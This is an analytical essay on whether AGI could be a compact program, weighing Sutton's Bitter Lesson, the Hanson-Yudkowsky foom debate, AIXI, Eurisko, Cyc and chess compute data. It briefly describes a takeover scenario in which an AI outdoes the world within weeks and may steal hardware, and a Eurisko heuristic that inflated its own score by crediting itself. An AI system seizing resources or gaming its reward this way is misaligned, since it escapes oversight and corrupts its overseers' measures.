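# Does the success of compute-heavy general methods count against a compact AGI?

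## The expectation of a compact AGI and the bitter lesson

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a system that can learn and do roughly all the intellectual work that people can. Some of the first people to worry about its risks expected AGI to be compact, meaning a small, cleverly designed program that a small team could write and run on modest hardware. Others expected progress to come mainly from compute, the amount of calculation used to train or run a system, measured in arithmetic operations (FLOP). The best-known statement of this second view is *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) by Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning. Sutton argued that over seventy years of AI research, general methods running on ever more compute kept beating programs that relied on people's own understanding of a subject. Many readers now treat that history as evidence that AGI will not be compact.

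Whether AGI could be compact affects who could build it and how much warning everyone else would get. Robin Hanson, an economist, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued the point on a shared blog in 2008 and in person in 2011. In *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013) called the extreme case a "brain in a box in a basement", in which a small project switches on a program that knows almost nothing, and a few weeks later the program can outdo the rest of the world. ("Foom" is their word for such a burst of self-improvement.) Hanson put the chance of a single hand-coded AI making that jump suddenly and without warning at less than 1%, and took Yudkowsky's figure to be over 10%. A compute-heavy AGI doesn't fit this scenario well, because a project that needs a data centre has suppliers, lenders, a power contract and a building that people can see. *Yudkowsky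 vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the two men's predictions, adds that if an AI that is already running needs more hardware to get smarter, it has to rent, buy or steal it, which may slow it down and is easier to notice.

### Four senses of "compact"

It is easy to agree that AGI will or won't be compact while meaning different things by the word. At least four senses are in use:

- Short program: the source code that people must write is small.
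- Few insights: a handful of discoveries separates existing AI from AGI.
- Little learned content: the finished system needs little stored knowledge.
- Little compute: people can train and run the system on modest hardware.

Program length and learned content are the pair most often confused. People write the code that sets up and trains a neural network, and training then sets the parameters, the numbers that hold what the network has learned. A few hundred lines of code can produce a network with billions of parameters, so a short program can have a great deal of learned content.

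A much simpler task, testing whether a number is prime, shows how widely programs can differ in code length, stored knowledge, computation and the insights they require. The крudest program divides the number by 2, 3, 4 and so on up to its square root. It needs only a few lines of code, one simple idea and no stored knowledge, but a hundred-digit number can require about 10^50 divisions, which no computer will ever finish. Another program could look the number up in a stored table of primes. Lookup takes almost no computation, but a table of the primes below a trillion already has about 38 billion entries and is still useless for hundred-digit numbers. The tests in real cryptographic software are short, store next to nothing and answer in a fraction of a second, but they require more insights. They rely on a theorem that Fermat stated in 1640 and on refinements that Gary Miller and Michael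 Rabin added more than three centuries later. A programmer could also write a separate divisibility rule for each prime by hand, until the source code ran to thousands of pages.

Whether primality testing is compact therefore depends on the method and the sense of "compact". The example also suggests that insights and compute can substitute for each other. Fermat, Miller and Rabin reduced the computation needed by an enormous factor compared with trial division, but they did not make the program much shorter.

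AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, takes this to the limit. The agent acts in steps. At each step it chooses an action *a*, then receives an observation *o* and a reward *r*, and it wants the largest total reward up to some final step *m*. Its choice at step *k* fits in one line:

```
a_k = argmax Σ  ...  max Σ  (r_k + ... + r_m) · Σ 2^(-length(q))
       a_k  o_k r_k   a_m o_m r_m                q
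```

The last sum runs over every program *q* that, given the agent's actions, would output exactly the observations and rewards in question. Each such program is a hypothesis about how the world works. Each extra bit of length halves a program's weight, so simpler hypotheses count for more. Read from right to left, the formula describes how AIXI weighs all the possible worlds that fit its experience, calculates the expected reward of every course of action, assuming it will keep choosing well, and takes the best first step.

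Nothing in that line concerns language, physics or other people, and AIXI starts with no knowledge. Measured by program length, it is about as compact as a design for general intelligence could be. But no computer can evaluate the line exactly, because there are infinitely many programs to consider and no general procedure can tell which of them will ever finish. Hutter also described a reduced version that considers only programs of up to *l* bits and lets each run for a time *t*. It needs on the order of *t* × 2^*l* steps for every action. Even with *l* at 1,000 bits (125 bytes), which is far too little for an interesting model of the world, 2^*l* is about 10^301.

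AIXI does not show that we already have the insights needed for AGI. Bayesian updating means weighing hypotheses by how well they predicted the evidence. Yudkowsky conceded in 2011 that he could not simply name it as the master trick behind intelligence, because nobody can compute it over the full range of hypotheses. A real system has to approximate it, so the discoveries still missing in 2011 were about how to approximate it well with a feasible amount of compute.

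A short definition also leaves open how much a finished system must know. The essay *Complexity and Intelligence* uses the example of the Mandelbrot set, a figure with endless swirls of detail that a tiny program can draw from one simple equation. Picking out one particular swirl takes additional bits to specify its location. Knowledge of the actual world resembles that single swirl. Even if the laws of physics are brief, knowing them isn't enough to know which drugs interact or what a given customer wants, and a machine that does human work needs to get that information from somewhere.

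The four senses of "compact" affect the basement scenario in different ways. Compute determines who can try, since a small team can't use a ten-page program that takes a power station to train. The number of missing insights affects how sudden the arrival is. If one discovery remains, one group may make it before anyone else does, whereas thirty discoveries will be scattered among rival groups and spread between them, as Hanson pointed out in the 2011 debate. Learned content determines how long a new program takes to become competent after someone switches it on. Program length matters least to the worry, although it's what "compact" first brings to mind.

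### What Yudkowsky and Hanson expected

Yudkowsky's best-known estimate is that AI seems to lack about ten major insights. He explained it in his 2011 debate with Hanson at the trading firm Jane Street Capital. His method was to read through *The MIT Encyclopedia of the Cognitive Sciences*, take Judea Pearl's work on causality as an example of one real insight, and ask how many more of that size were missing. He ruled out one and a thousand and doubted that it was a hundred, but he called the figure an intuition and said it was hard to quantify. He also argued from the size of the genome that the design of the human brain was "not a very complicated artifact" compared with Windows Vista. Later in the debate he wondered whether a small secretive project might need to find only five of the insights itself, with industry publishing the other ten or so without realising what they were for.

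The hardware claim is bolder and has less support. In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec forecast that the supercomputers of 2008 would match the human brain in raw power. In a blog comment of December 2008, Yudkowsky suspected that Moravec had overestimated the computing power needed. He thought a mind roughly as formidable as a human's could run on an ordinary desktop computer of the day, or maybe on one from 1996. He reasoned that evolution was not a clever designer, so the brain should contain much waste that could be removed, and that neurons fire only about a hundred times a second, which must force the brain to use inefficient algorithms. He called this "a very rough eyeball estimate, no real numbers behind it", a caveat that should be included whenever the desktop figure is quoted as a forecast.

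His considered view, in a long technical essay of 2013, was softer. He expected AI to be mostly about algorithms rather than lots of hardware, but could not rule out that a large agency would build it with huge amounts of hardware from the start. He also thought brute force could work. In 2008 he listed five ways in which people hoped to get AI without understanding intelligence. One was to evolve a mind by simulated natural selection, which he said would work with enough resources, though it might take a computer the size of the Moon. Another was to buy a supercomputer as powerful as the brain and run the most advanced neural network algorithms on it, but he did not say that this would work. He objected to such methods partly because, he argued, someone who does not know how an AI works has no grounds for predicting that it will behave well. His expectation of a compact AGI was therefore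 partly a preference about how people ought to build one, which evidence about which methods succeed cannot refute.

Yudkowsky expected an AGI to contain little knowledge on its first day, though a grown one would contain an enormous amount. He held that intelligence is the ability to learn many things, and that knowing many things is a product of that ability. He expected a well-designed mind to need less data and fewer operations than a human to learn the same thing, so a small group of programmers could teach it at first. It would then gather more knowledge from the internet on its own.

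Hanson, who had spent nine years as a computer researcher before turning to economics, disagreed on nearly all of this. He divided a system into its architecture, the most important and least modular features of its design, and its content, the many small modular pieces. He compared minds to New York, which is valuable because of the countless particular things in it. A new city built in a desert with a better street plan would attract few people. He thought that a human brain similarly holds a vast stock of useful routines and facts, which a machine must somehow inherit to compete with it. He cited the economic literature on innovation, in which most value comes from many small improvements, and older AI researchers, who told him that each new architecture was a rearrangement of earlier ones. He wrote in 2011 that most successes in AI come when hardware gets cheap enough to apply old methods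 more vigorously. He forecast that the abilities of future superintelligences would come mainly from "vast mental content and computational resources", with general architectural innovations as minor additions.

Hanson also used arithmetic to argue against a few big insights being enough. Twenty deep insights that each made a system twice as effective would together multiply its power by 2^20, or about a million, which he judged nowhere near enough. In a comment a few days later, he wrote that the world has about ten orders of magnitude of humans, so a machine that could take over must exceed one human by roughly that factor. A million is only six orders of magnitude. The arithmetic is sound for a takeover, but a machine that merely equals one competent person needs none of those ten orders of magnitude, so a compact AGI could exist even if Hanson was right about foom.

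Yudkowsky's best reply was that Hanson had to show both that a capable mind requires a lot of content and that there is no general trick for producing content quickly. His example of such a trick was science. Chemistry and biology share the experimental method, and once people had it, they quickly developed the special skills of each field. Hanson answered that the growth of science needed enough people and communication rather than any change in brains, and that innovation since then has mostly consisted of small gains. Neither could settle the question with the evidence available in 2011, and they resumed the argument in 2017 over the Go program AlphaGo Zero. Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, defends a present-day version of the expectation that AGI will be compact.

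### Seed AI and "physics envy"

Yudkowsky's small beginning was called a seed AI, a first AI program designed to improve its own code until it far exceeds its makers. According to *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, the Singularity Institute, which he founded and which later became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was openly seeking money in 2006 to create self-improving AI. The word "seed" suggests something tiny that contains the whole plan, and critics of the expectation of a compact AGI often picture a page of brilliant mathematics.

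An earlier paper, Yudkowsky's *Levels of Organization in General Intelligence* (2002), gives a different picture. Yudkowsky wrote that intelligence is "the complex expression of a complex set of principles", and he blamed AI's past failures on the search for a single essence of intelligence, which he called "physics envy". Physicists win prizes for finding one equation that underlies many phenomena, and AI researchers had hoped to do the same, relying entirely on logic, then on parallel processing, then on fuzziness. But evolution has no particular tendency to build simple and general mechanisms. In his account, a mind is a "supersystem" of specialised parts that depend on one another, as a body depends on its heart, so removing one part would stop the whole system rather than make the mind slightly worse.

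The seed in that paper begins as a full set of such parts, each primitive but designed from the outset to work with the others. The parts then use what little intelligence they have together to build more. Yudkowsky warned that primitive does not mean architecturally simple, and that a mind far below the human level might still need a tremendous amount of functional complexity. He mentions the "complex supersystem" and seed AI together in his announcement of the draft, in Foresight Institute's *Singularity Institute releases 'Levels of Organization'*, so he evidently saw no conflict between them. A seed AI as conceived in 2002 was small relative to what it would become, but it was not a short program in any ordinary sense.

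He later moved away from the paper. In *My Naturalistic Awakening* he said that he wrote it before he grasped the general idea of an optimisation process, while he was still looking to the human brain for inspiration. Even so, his 2011 figure of "about ten" insights rules out a single master principle as firmly as the paper did. A program based on ten insights can also be very long, just as an airliner based on a few principles of flight has millions of parts.

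In *How Intelligible is Intelligence?*, a MIRI paper, Salamon, Rayhawk and Kramár treated the matter as something for forecasters to estimate. They asked how far *efficient* algorithms for general intelligence follow from simple general principles, as results in physics do. The restriction to efficient algorithms matters because AIXI follows from simple principles but is hopelessly inefficient, so its existence doesn't answer their question.

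### Sutton's argument

Sutton's essay is about a thousand words long, and people quote its conclusion more often than its reasoning. Two terms carry it. Search means trying out many possible moves, plans or answers and keeping the best. Learning means adjusting a system's parameters from data or experience. Both are general methods in the sense that matters here: they work across many subjects and keep improving as people give them more compute. Their rival is hand-engineered knowledge, the facts, rules or features about a subject that people write into a program. The essay rests on four observations about the history of the field:

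1. Researchers have often tried to build knowledge into their programs.
2. This always helps in the short term, and the researchers enjoy it.
3. In the long run the gains level off, and the built-in knowledge even holds back further progress.
4. The breakthrough eventually comes from the opposite approach, which scales up computation through search and learning.

Sutton supports them with short histories of computer chess, computer Go, speech recognition and computer vision. He attributes the pattern to the price of computation, which has fallen exponentially for decades. The available compute looks fixed within a single research project, and a researcher who treats it as fixed can do little to improve results except add human knowledge. But the assumption fails over a slightly longer period. If the price halves every two years, the same budget buys 32 times as much compute after ten years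 and about a thousand times as much after twenty. A method that can use the extra compute improves with it, while a hand-written rule about chess or phonemes does not.

The cause explains why hand-engineered knowledge falls behind, but Sutton gives two further reasons why it does harm. Researchers have limited time, and encoding expertise leaves them less of it for methods that scale. Programs full of human knowledge also tend to grow complicated in ways that make general methods hard to apply to them. He accepts that the two approaches need not conflict in principle.

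Sutton draws two lessons. The first is that general methods that use computation are "ultimately the most effective, and by a large margin". The second is that researchers should stop looking for simple ways to write down the contents of minds, such as space, objects, other agents and symmetries, because these reflect an outside world of endless complexity. Researchers should instead build in only the "meta-methods" that can find and capture that complexity.

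This inductive argument has gaps. Sutton presents his four histories as prominent examples of researchers learning the lesson late. He chose them because they fit, so nobody can estimate a success rate from them. Michael Nielsen, a scientist and writer who published notes on the essay, objected to the word "ultimately" because it could mean five years or a hundred, which doesn't help someone choosing a method today. He guessed, admitting that he had no evidence, that a program relying purely on learning from self-play would have lost badly to the chess machines of 1997. He also pointed out that human mathematical understanding has contributed far more than faster chips to factoring large integers.

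The examples from physics in Nielsen's notes are more damaging to the bitter lesson, because they concern learning systems. Kyle Cranmer, a physicist, reported that some problems in lattice field theory are nearly hopeless for standard deep learning but become workable once researchers build in the symmetries of the theory. Sutton lists symmetries among the things to leave out. Danilo Rezende of DeepMind suggested that the lesson holds best where human knowledge of a subject is weak or hard to put into mathematics, which would fit both Sutton's view and Cranmer's report. This limit does little to weaken the lesson for AGI, since nobody has a precise mathematics of everyday competence, but it does mean that the advice to build in nothing about the subject is too strong as a general rule.

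Even if Sutton's whole argument is right, though, it does not count against a compact AGI in every sense. Taken as a specification, his design advice describes a short program, in which people write the method of discovery and leave out everything the method can discover. In his account of chess, the researchers who lost had relied on a large stock of human understanding, and he calls the winning approach "simpler". The essay therefore gives some support to the expectation that AGI will consist of a modest amount of source code.

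"The Bitter Lesson" contains very little about how many insights are still missing. Sutton names two families of methods that seem to scale without limit, but does not say whether the existing methods in those families are good enough or how many better ones remain to be found. In his passage on speech recognition, massive computation became useful once "a means was found to put it to good use", and someone had to discover that means. A reader could accept all of the essay's historical examples and believe that AGI requires either two or two hundred more such discoveries.

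Sutton's real disagreement with the expectation of a compact AGI is over how much the system must learn, if anyone ever expected a finished AGI to know little. The world is endlessly complex, so the machine has to capture a great deal of that complexity, and Sutton credits modern speech recognition partly to huge training sets. Hanson had said much the same about how much a machine must know. But he also defended Cyc, Douglas Lenat's attempt to have people enter common-sense knowledge by hand, which is the kind of project Sutton warns against. Yudkowsky, who thought Cyc worthless, is closer to Sutton on this point. Sutton's wish for agents "that can discover like we can" resembles what Yudkowsky was writing on his blog in 2008.

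The remaining issue is compute, where the essay does count against an AGI that runs on a 1996 desktop. Sutton compares methods that people tried while compute was getting cheaper, and finds that those able to use more of it won. This shows that extra compute helps, but it doesn't establish the minimum an AGI requires, just as the success of trial division on a faster machine wouldn't establish the minimum for testing primes. He also doesn't separate the compute needed to train a system from the compute needed to run it, and a system could need a lot for one and little for the other. What counts as "modest hardware" also changes quickly if the price of compute falls as fast as his argument requires.

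Sutton and Yudkowsky therefore disagree less than is usually suggested, since both want a program that learns for itself. Yudkowsky expected that a well-understood learner would learn a great deal from little data and computation. Every learner in Sutton's histories did better with more of both, which makes this look less likely but doesn't rule out an undiscovered method that needs less. In 2008, Yudkowsky's candidate for the closest approach so far was Lenat's Eurisko, a program from the early 1980s, before Cyc, that rewrote its own rules. He thought it might still be the most sophisticated self-improving AI anyone had built.

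## Eurisko and Cyc: self-improving rules and hand-entered knowledge

Douglas Lenat tried both routes to general AI that Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about. From 1976 he worked on Eurisko, a program that rewrote its own rules of thumb, and from 1984 until his death in 2023 he led Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge by hand. He began Cyc because of what he thought had gone wrong with Eurisko, so together the two projects tested what a program needs before it can learn for itself.

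### How Eurisko worked

Eurisko grew out of AM, a program that looked for interesting ideas in elementary mathematics. AM stored each concept as a few lines of Lisp code and made small changes to that code. It used 243 heuristics (rules of thumb) to pick which changes to try and which results to keep. Starting from set theory, it rediscovered prime numbers, but eventually it found little that was new. Lenat and Brown, in *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work*, attributed this to AM's inability to find powerful new heuristics for the new areas it had reached.

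Lenat's remedy was to make heuristics another subject for the program to explore. *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that works through lists of tasks. It takes the task with the highest rating, finds the heuristics that might help, runs them, and records their running time and results. Every concept has a score from 0 to 1,000 that rises or falls with its record. Eurisko stores heuristics in the same format as everything else, so one heuristic can operate on another.

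For example, one heuristic was to generalise any operation that had often succeeded. Eurisko applied it to a heuristic called H12, which ran only when all its conditions held, and made a copy that needed only one of them to hold. The copy came up as a candidate far more often but was useful no more often than the original. Eurisko deleted the copy and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Eurisko followed the new rules only some of the time while it tracked their results, and two of them became permanent, one in altered form.

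Lenat took about six years to get this to work, mainly because of the format of the heuristics. Each early heuristic had one "if" part and one "then" part, each a block of Lisp averaging about 60 lines, and small changes to these blocks nearly always produced useless results. He gradually split them into dozens of labelled fields of about three lines each, and the same kinds of change began to produce usable heuristics. Eurisko later added fields of its own, about one for every seven heuristics it found, but a person had to discover that the format mattered before the program could improve itself at all.

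### The Traveller fleets

Eurisko is best known for winning a national tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller in 1981 and again in 1982. Each player had a trillion credits to spend on a fleet of up to 100 ships, and each ship had about 50 adjustable features. To describe the game's rules, Lenat typed in 146 concepts of about half a page each, more than 70 pages in total. He also supplied a conventional starting fleet of twenty large ships.

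Eurisko altered the fleet, simulated a battle between the old and new versions, and compared the winner with the loser. It then wrote general rules that would have favoured the winner, checked them against earlier battles, and used the rules that passed to guide the next round of changes. George Johnson's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own*, published by the Alicia Patterson Foundation, likens this to natural selection. For instance, energy guns lost their value once simulated ships had enough armour to be immune to them. The most general rule Eurisko found was that the best choice is usually nearly, but not quite, extreme.

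The resulting fleet had 96 ships, 75 of them slow, heavily armoured and armed with many small weapons. Most of its opponents had about twenty large ships with huge guns. In a typical battle, Eurisko lost 15 ships in the first exchange of fire and the enemy lost 5, which left 81 against 15. After three more exchanges, Eurisko had 46 ships left and the enemy had 1.

Many of Eurisko's discoveries were loopholes. Under the rules, a hit on the crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so 370 people became 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit still left enough crew. The organisers changed the rules for 1982 and made many of the old designs illegal, but Eurisko's "nearly extreme" rule still applied and helped it find a new winning fleet. The rule did generalise, though only from one version of a game to the next.

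Lenat split the credit for winning at Traveller "about 60/40%" in his own favour and thought that neither he nor Eurisko could have won alone. Nobody involved had played the game before the first tournament, so he was not passing on an expert's knowledge. But he went through the results every morning, deleted heuristics he thought invalid and rewarded those he understood and liked. The runner-up in 1981 had a similar, less extreme fleet, so at least one human player had found much of the same strategy. Lenat won that final by pointing out a way to force an endless stalemate, and his opponent gave up without a shot being fired.

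### Why Eurisko stalled

Outside Traveller, the results were uneven. In mathematics, Eurisko considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and rated 200 of them interesting, but it devised no powerful new heuristic specific to set theory or number theory. It did better at designing three-dimensional computer chips, where about one plausible candidate in 500 was interesting. In both Traveller and chip design, the program could test ideas by simulation, and people had explored few of the possibilities. Most problems can't be simulated so easily, so these successes are weak evidence of how Eurisko would have done on them.

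Lenat stored the program's control procedure as ordinary concepts so that Eurisko could improve it, but he reported that this "has always resulted in bugs". One new heuristic reached almost the highest possible score by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever another rule produced something valuable. Lenat eventually prevented the program from changing a small core of its code. Eurisko sometimes made parts of its own code faster, but it never improved the process it used to make improvements, which a seed AI would have to do.

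The 1983 paper is optimistic and doesn't report that Eurisko finally stalled. Lenat later concluded that Eurisko ran out of ideas much as AM had, because the heuristics for finding heuristics also stopped working after a few successes. He thought people escape such dead ends by drawing analogies with the enormous number of other things they know. A program that knows almost nothing has little to compare its problem with, so it learns slowly.

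In 2008, Yudkowsky gave another diagnosis, that Eurisko lacked "insight", meaning abstract knowledge of how a problem is structured, which lets people skip most of the search. He and Lenat both thought that Eurisko needed more knowledge, but Lenat wanted millions of ordinary facts and Yudkowsky wanted something general and much smaller. Hanson replied, in Hanson and Yudkowsky, that anyone who thinks Lenat built the best AI system ever should take seriously the lesson Lenat drew from it. Hanson's point is fair because Lenat knew the program best, but it doesn't show that Lenat was right, since he never ran a version of Eurisko with the missing knowledge added.

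### Cyc

Cyc was supposed to supply that knowledge. According to White_Flame, a programmer who describes finding the lost programs in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, Cyc was originally meant to assist Eurisko's discovery engine. Lenat planned for people to enter facts by hand until Cyc knew enough to read ordinary text, then learn on its own and finally run its own experiments. He called this priming the "knowledge pump".

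The facts take the form of assertions in a logical language, and an inference engine, a program that applies rules of logic, combines them into new ones. Two assertions and a conclusion look like this:

```
(#$isa #$Fido #$Dog)         Fido is a dog.
(#$genls #$Dog #$Mammal)     Every dog is a mammal.

(#$isa #$Fido #$Mammal)      Therefore Fido is a mammal.
```

The engine doesn't need an entry for the fact that Fido is a mammal, because it follows the link from dogs to mammals. Given another assertion that mammals have lungs, it can conclude that Fido has lungs too. Lenat wanted to include the facts that encyclopedias leave out because every reader knows them. In one of his early test passages, Napoleon died in 1821 and Wellington was greatly saddened. A reader can tell at once that Wellington outlived Napoleon, but a machine needs the fact that dead people don't grieve in order to infer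 this.

Wolfram (2023), in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, called this a very classic approach whose basic idea Aristotle and Leibniz would have recognised. He recalled that Lenat at first saw the main problem as searching for correct inferences. This search remained a problem as Cyc grew, because a general reasoner has to look for useful chains of inference among millions of assertions. By Lenat's later account, Cycorp, the company he founded to continue the work, ended up with more than 1,100 specialised reasoning modules. Most of the human effort still went into writing the assertions.

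Liu gives the fullest accounting in *Cyc*, an obituary for the project published in April 2025. Liu puts the total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million over forty years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence. That is roughly $7 and eight minutes of work per rule. Lenat said in 2001 that a typical person knows about 100 million such things. Entering them all at the same price would have cost about $700 million, which is less than AI companies now spend on a single large data centre, so money alone does not explain the failure. The larger problem was that Cyc never began to learn on its own, although Lenat had expected in 1990 that it would by about 1995.

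Cyc found paying users. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) reported that a new company, Lucid, was selling it. The Cleveland Clinic had used it to find patients for clinical studies. A doctor could ask in English for patients with a certain infection after a certain heart procedure, and Cyc would list them with its reasoning for each choice. But the project first had to add new medical information to the knowledge base, so covering this subject still required entering knowledge by hand.

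Those who knew the work judged it more kindly. In *Doug Lenat, 1950–2023*, Marcus quoted a researcher whose group had used Cyc's representations for decades. The researcher still considered Cyc the most expressive knowledge base, able to capture more of the range of human thought than the billion-fact databases now common in industry. That may well be true, but expressiveness was a means to an end, and Lenat's own test was whether Cyc would start to learn.

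### What Hanson and Yudkowsky predicted

Hanson defended Cyc in a December 2008 blog post. He found Lenat's theory plausible and praised the knowledge base for its "truly spectacular size, scope, and integration". He expected that, if knowing a lot mattered as much as Lenat thought, serious AI projects would import Cyc's knowledge into their own systems. But he acknowledged that Cyc still held only a small fraction of common sense, and he saw little reason in it to expect human-level AI soon.

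Yudkowsky thought the project hopeless and said he would not fear it even with a million programmers and a computer the size of a moon. His test for any supposed AI was to replace all the English names in it with random codes and see what it could still do. In the example above, Fido might become G17, dogs G52 and mammals G90. The engine would still conclude that G17 is a G90, but nothing would connect G52 with an animal that barks. Deep Blue, the chess computer, passes this test because it would play just as well whatever its pieces were called. Yudkowsky allowed that Cyc might know something about simple mathematical objects, but "certainly nothing about the real world".

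Hanson objected that the test is unfair to any system whose job is conversation. A person would also fail it if somebody replaced every word they heard and spoke with a random code. The language models that have since overtaken Cyc partly support this objection. They also start from arbitrary codes for words, yet a model that has learned only from text can say a good deal about dogs. If Yudkowsky meant that a machine can't get knowledge of the world from words alone, he was wrong. His narrower claim, that people can't give a machine that knowledge by typing in labelled facts, has held up.

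Yudkowsky was clearly right on the practical question. In 2011 Hanson conceded that Cyc might have too little information or have it in the wrong format. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM* sides with Yudkowsky on this point because the most advanced AI systems have not needed to import anything from Cyc. The systems did need an enormous amount of knowledge, as Hanson expected, but their builders supplied it by training them on text.

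A little over ten years before Sutton's essay on the bitter lesson, Yudkowsky, the leading advocate of a compact AGI, predicted the defeat of hand-entered knowledge, while his chief opponent defended Cyc. It is therefore a mistake to cite Cyc as a failure of Yudkowsky's programme.

### How much each failure proves

Cyc is about as far from a short program as AI research has gone, since people wrote tens of millions of assertions by hand. Its failure therefore counts against entering knowledge by hand, and slightly in favour of a short program that acquires knowledge by itself. Cyc is only one project, with its own logical language, and its developers were often secretive. Hanson noted in 2008 that critics had objected to many of its particular choices. But it is hard to blame the failure on a lack of effort, since people spent 2,000 person-years on the project.

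The failure doesn't support the idea that a finished AGI could know very little. Wolfram wholeheartedly agreed with Lenat that a useful AI must have lots of knowledge of the world built in. Lenat's mistake was in how he tried to build that knowledge in.

Eurisko's stall is much weaker evidence. A small program that improved its own rules stopped making progress, which is what someone who doubts the basement scenario would expect. But this was one program, largely one man's work, and its self-improvement did not extend to its own control procedure. It also had very little compute. The Traveller work took 1,300 hours on a Xerox Lisp machine, and each simulated battle lasted between 2 and 30 minutes, so there was time for at most 39,000 battles. Even at a generous million instructions per second, the machine would have executed about five trillion instructions in that time, and a modern graphics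 card can do more arithmetic operations than that in a second.

Eurisko's Traveller victories are weak evidence for a compact AGI, because Lenat removed bad rules from the program every day and the game was full of loopholes.

For forty years outsiders could not check which explanation of the stall was right, because Lenat never published the code and said in later life that he had not kept a copy. In November 2023 White_Flame searched for filenames from Lenat's thesis and found AM, Eurisko and files for the Traveller work in an archive of Stanford's old AI computer. A password had protected the files until Lenat died. Another programmer soon had Eurisko running with almost no changes, and *EURISKO*, by seveno4, gives instructions for running it on an ordinary computer.

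White_Flame doubts that anyone will extend the old code without redesigning it completely, but running it unchanged for longer would still be informative. If Eurisko stalls at the same point with a million times the compute and no one removing its bad rules, then slow hardware was not the main problem, and the explanations Lenat and Yudkowsky gave become more likely. If it keeps finding useful heuristics, Lenat may have abandoned it too early.

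## Chess: from Deep Blue to Stockfish

People have run a modern chess program at the speed of a 1990s computer and a 1990s program at modern speed, which helps to separate the effect of faster hardware from that of better design. Nobody has yet run a similar test on Eurisko by giving it a million times the compute. Chess is also the first of Sutton's four histories. In 1997 IBM's Deep Blue defeated the world champion, Garry Kasparov, and Sutton attributes the win to massive, deep search.

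### How a program chooses a move

A chess program looks ahead through possible sequences of moves and scores the position at the end of each one. The simplest way to score a position is to add up the values of the program's pieces (a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9) and subtract the opponent's total. The program then works backwards from these scores, assuming each side will choose the move that is best for itself. Suppose the opponent has two replies to move A, which lead to scores of +3 and −1, and two replies to move B, which lead to 0 and +2. The opponent would pick the lower score each time, so A is worth −1 and B is worth 0, and the program plays B.

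The number of positions grows very quickly with search depth. White has 20 first moves and Black has 20 replies, which makes 400 positions after one move each. Later in the game a player often has 30 or more legal moves. With exactly 30 at every turn, a search *d* plies deep (a ply is one move by one side) ends in 30^*d* positions.

A method called alpha-beta pruning lets the program skip most of them. Suppose it already knows that B is worth 0, and the first reply it examines to a third move, C, costs it a rook. It can drop C at once, because the opponent's other replies could only make C worse. If the program always happens to examine the best move first, it needs to score only about 2 × 30^(*d*/2) positions:

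| Depth in plies | Every position | Best case with alpha-beta |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 900 | 59 |
| 4 | 810,000 | 1,799 |
| 6 | 729 million | 53,999 |
| 8 | 656 billion | 1.6 million |
| 12 | 5.3 × 10^17 | 1.5 billion |

A machine that scores 200 million positions a second would need about 84 years to search 12 plies in full and about seven seconds with pruning. Both searches find a move of the same value. At that depth, one insight can cut the compute needed by a factor of more than 300 million.

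### Deep Blue's speed and its chess knowledge

Deep Blue beat Kasparov by 3.5 points to 2.5 in May 1997, a year after an earlier version had lost to him by 4 to 2. Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001) describe its design in *Deep Blue*. One ordinary processor searched the first few plies and passed the resulting positions to 29 others. These searched a little further, then passed positions to 480 chips made only for chess, which usually searched the last four or five plies. The machine searched nearly 200 million positions a second when the position was quiet, and averaged 126 million over its longer searches in the match. In three minutes it could search all lines to about 12 plies, and it followed some sequences of forced moves much further.

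The chips also contained much hand-engineered knowledge, which Sutton passes over. Each chip recognised about 8,000 patterns and added up the values of those it found. The value of a rook, for example, depended partly on which pawns stood on its file (its column of squares), whether enemy pieces guarded the far end, and how close the file was to the centre. If the pawn in front of the rook might soon capture something and open the file, the chip gave the rook about half the value of an open file. Campbell and colleagues considered this rule critical in the second game of the 1997 match. They and their advisers created or tuned most of the patterns and values by hand. Grandmasters also prepared about 4,000 opening positions, and a summary of 700,000 grandmaster games nudged Deep Blue towards moves that experts had favoured.

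The designers' priorities shifted from speed to evaluation as the project went on. Hsu (1999), in *IBM's deep blue chess grandmaster chips*, recalled that they had at first emphasised speed, and that he had wanted to see what would happen if a machine like Belle, an earlier chess computer, ran a thousand times faster. But slides from the Hot Chips conference describe the later chip's speed as secondary and set the goal of including every evaluation term found in chess books. After the 1996 defeat, the team more than doubled the number of chips, but it judged the search good enough and spent the vast majority of its time before the rematch on the evaluation.

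Sutton can fairly reply that all this knowledge served the search. A pattern was useful only if a chip could check it millions of times a second, and Deep Blue didn't try to pick out a few promising moves as a human player does. He is right that this kind of search won. But Deep Blue's makers added more hand-engineered knowledge before they won, so the match doesn't show that such knowledge held the machine back. It also doesn't show that the knowledge made the difference, because they added chips at the same time and six games are too few to separate the two causes.

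### How closely strength followed compute

A longer record gives compute more of the credit. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, compared performance with computing power in five fields. Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's program of 1957 to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. They measured compute by the number of positions a program examined each second, and strength in Elo points, a scale on which the gap between two players predicts their results:

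```
expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(-gap/400))
```

A player who is 200 points ahead should score about 76%. The straight line that best fits the 31 programs in the main analysis is:

```
Elo = 1,078 + 242 × log10(positions per second)
```

Each tenfold rise in compute therefore went with 242 more points, or about 73 for each doubling. Differences in compute predicted 88% of the variation in strength. The remaining 12% covers everything else, including any improvement in algorithms that was independent of compute. When planning its hardware, the Deep Blue team had estimated a similar gain of 200 points for each tenfold increase in speed.

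The other four fields showed the same general pattern:

| Field | Change with ten times the compute | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points on a 100-point accuracy scale | 87% |
| Weather forecasting | error about a third of a degree Fahrenheit lower | 73% to 94% |
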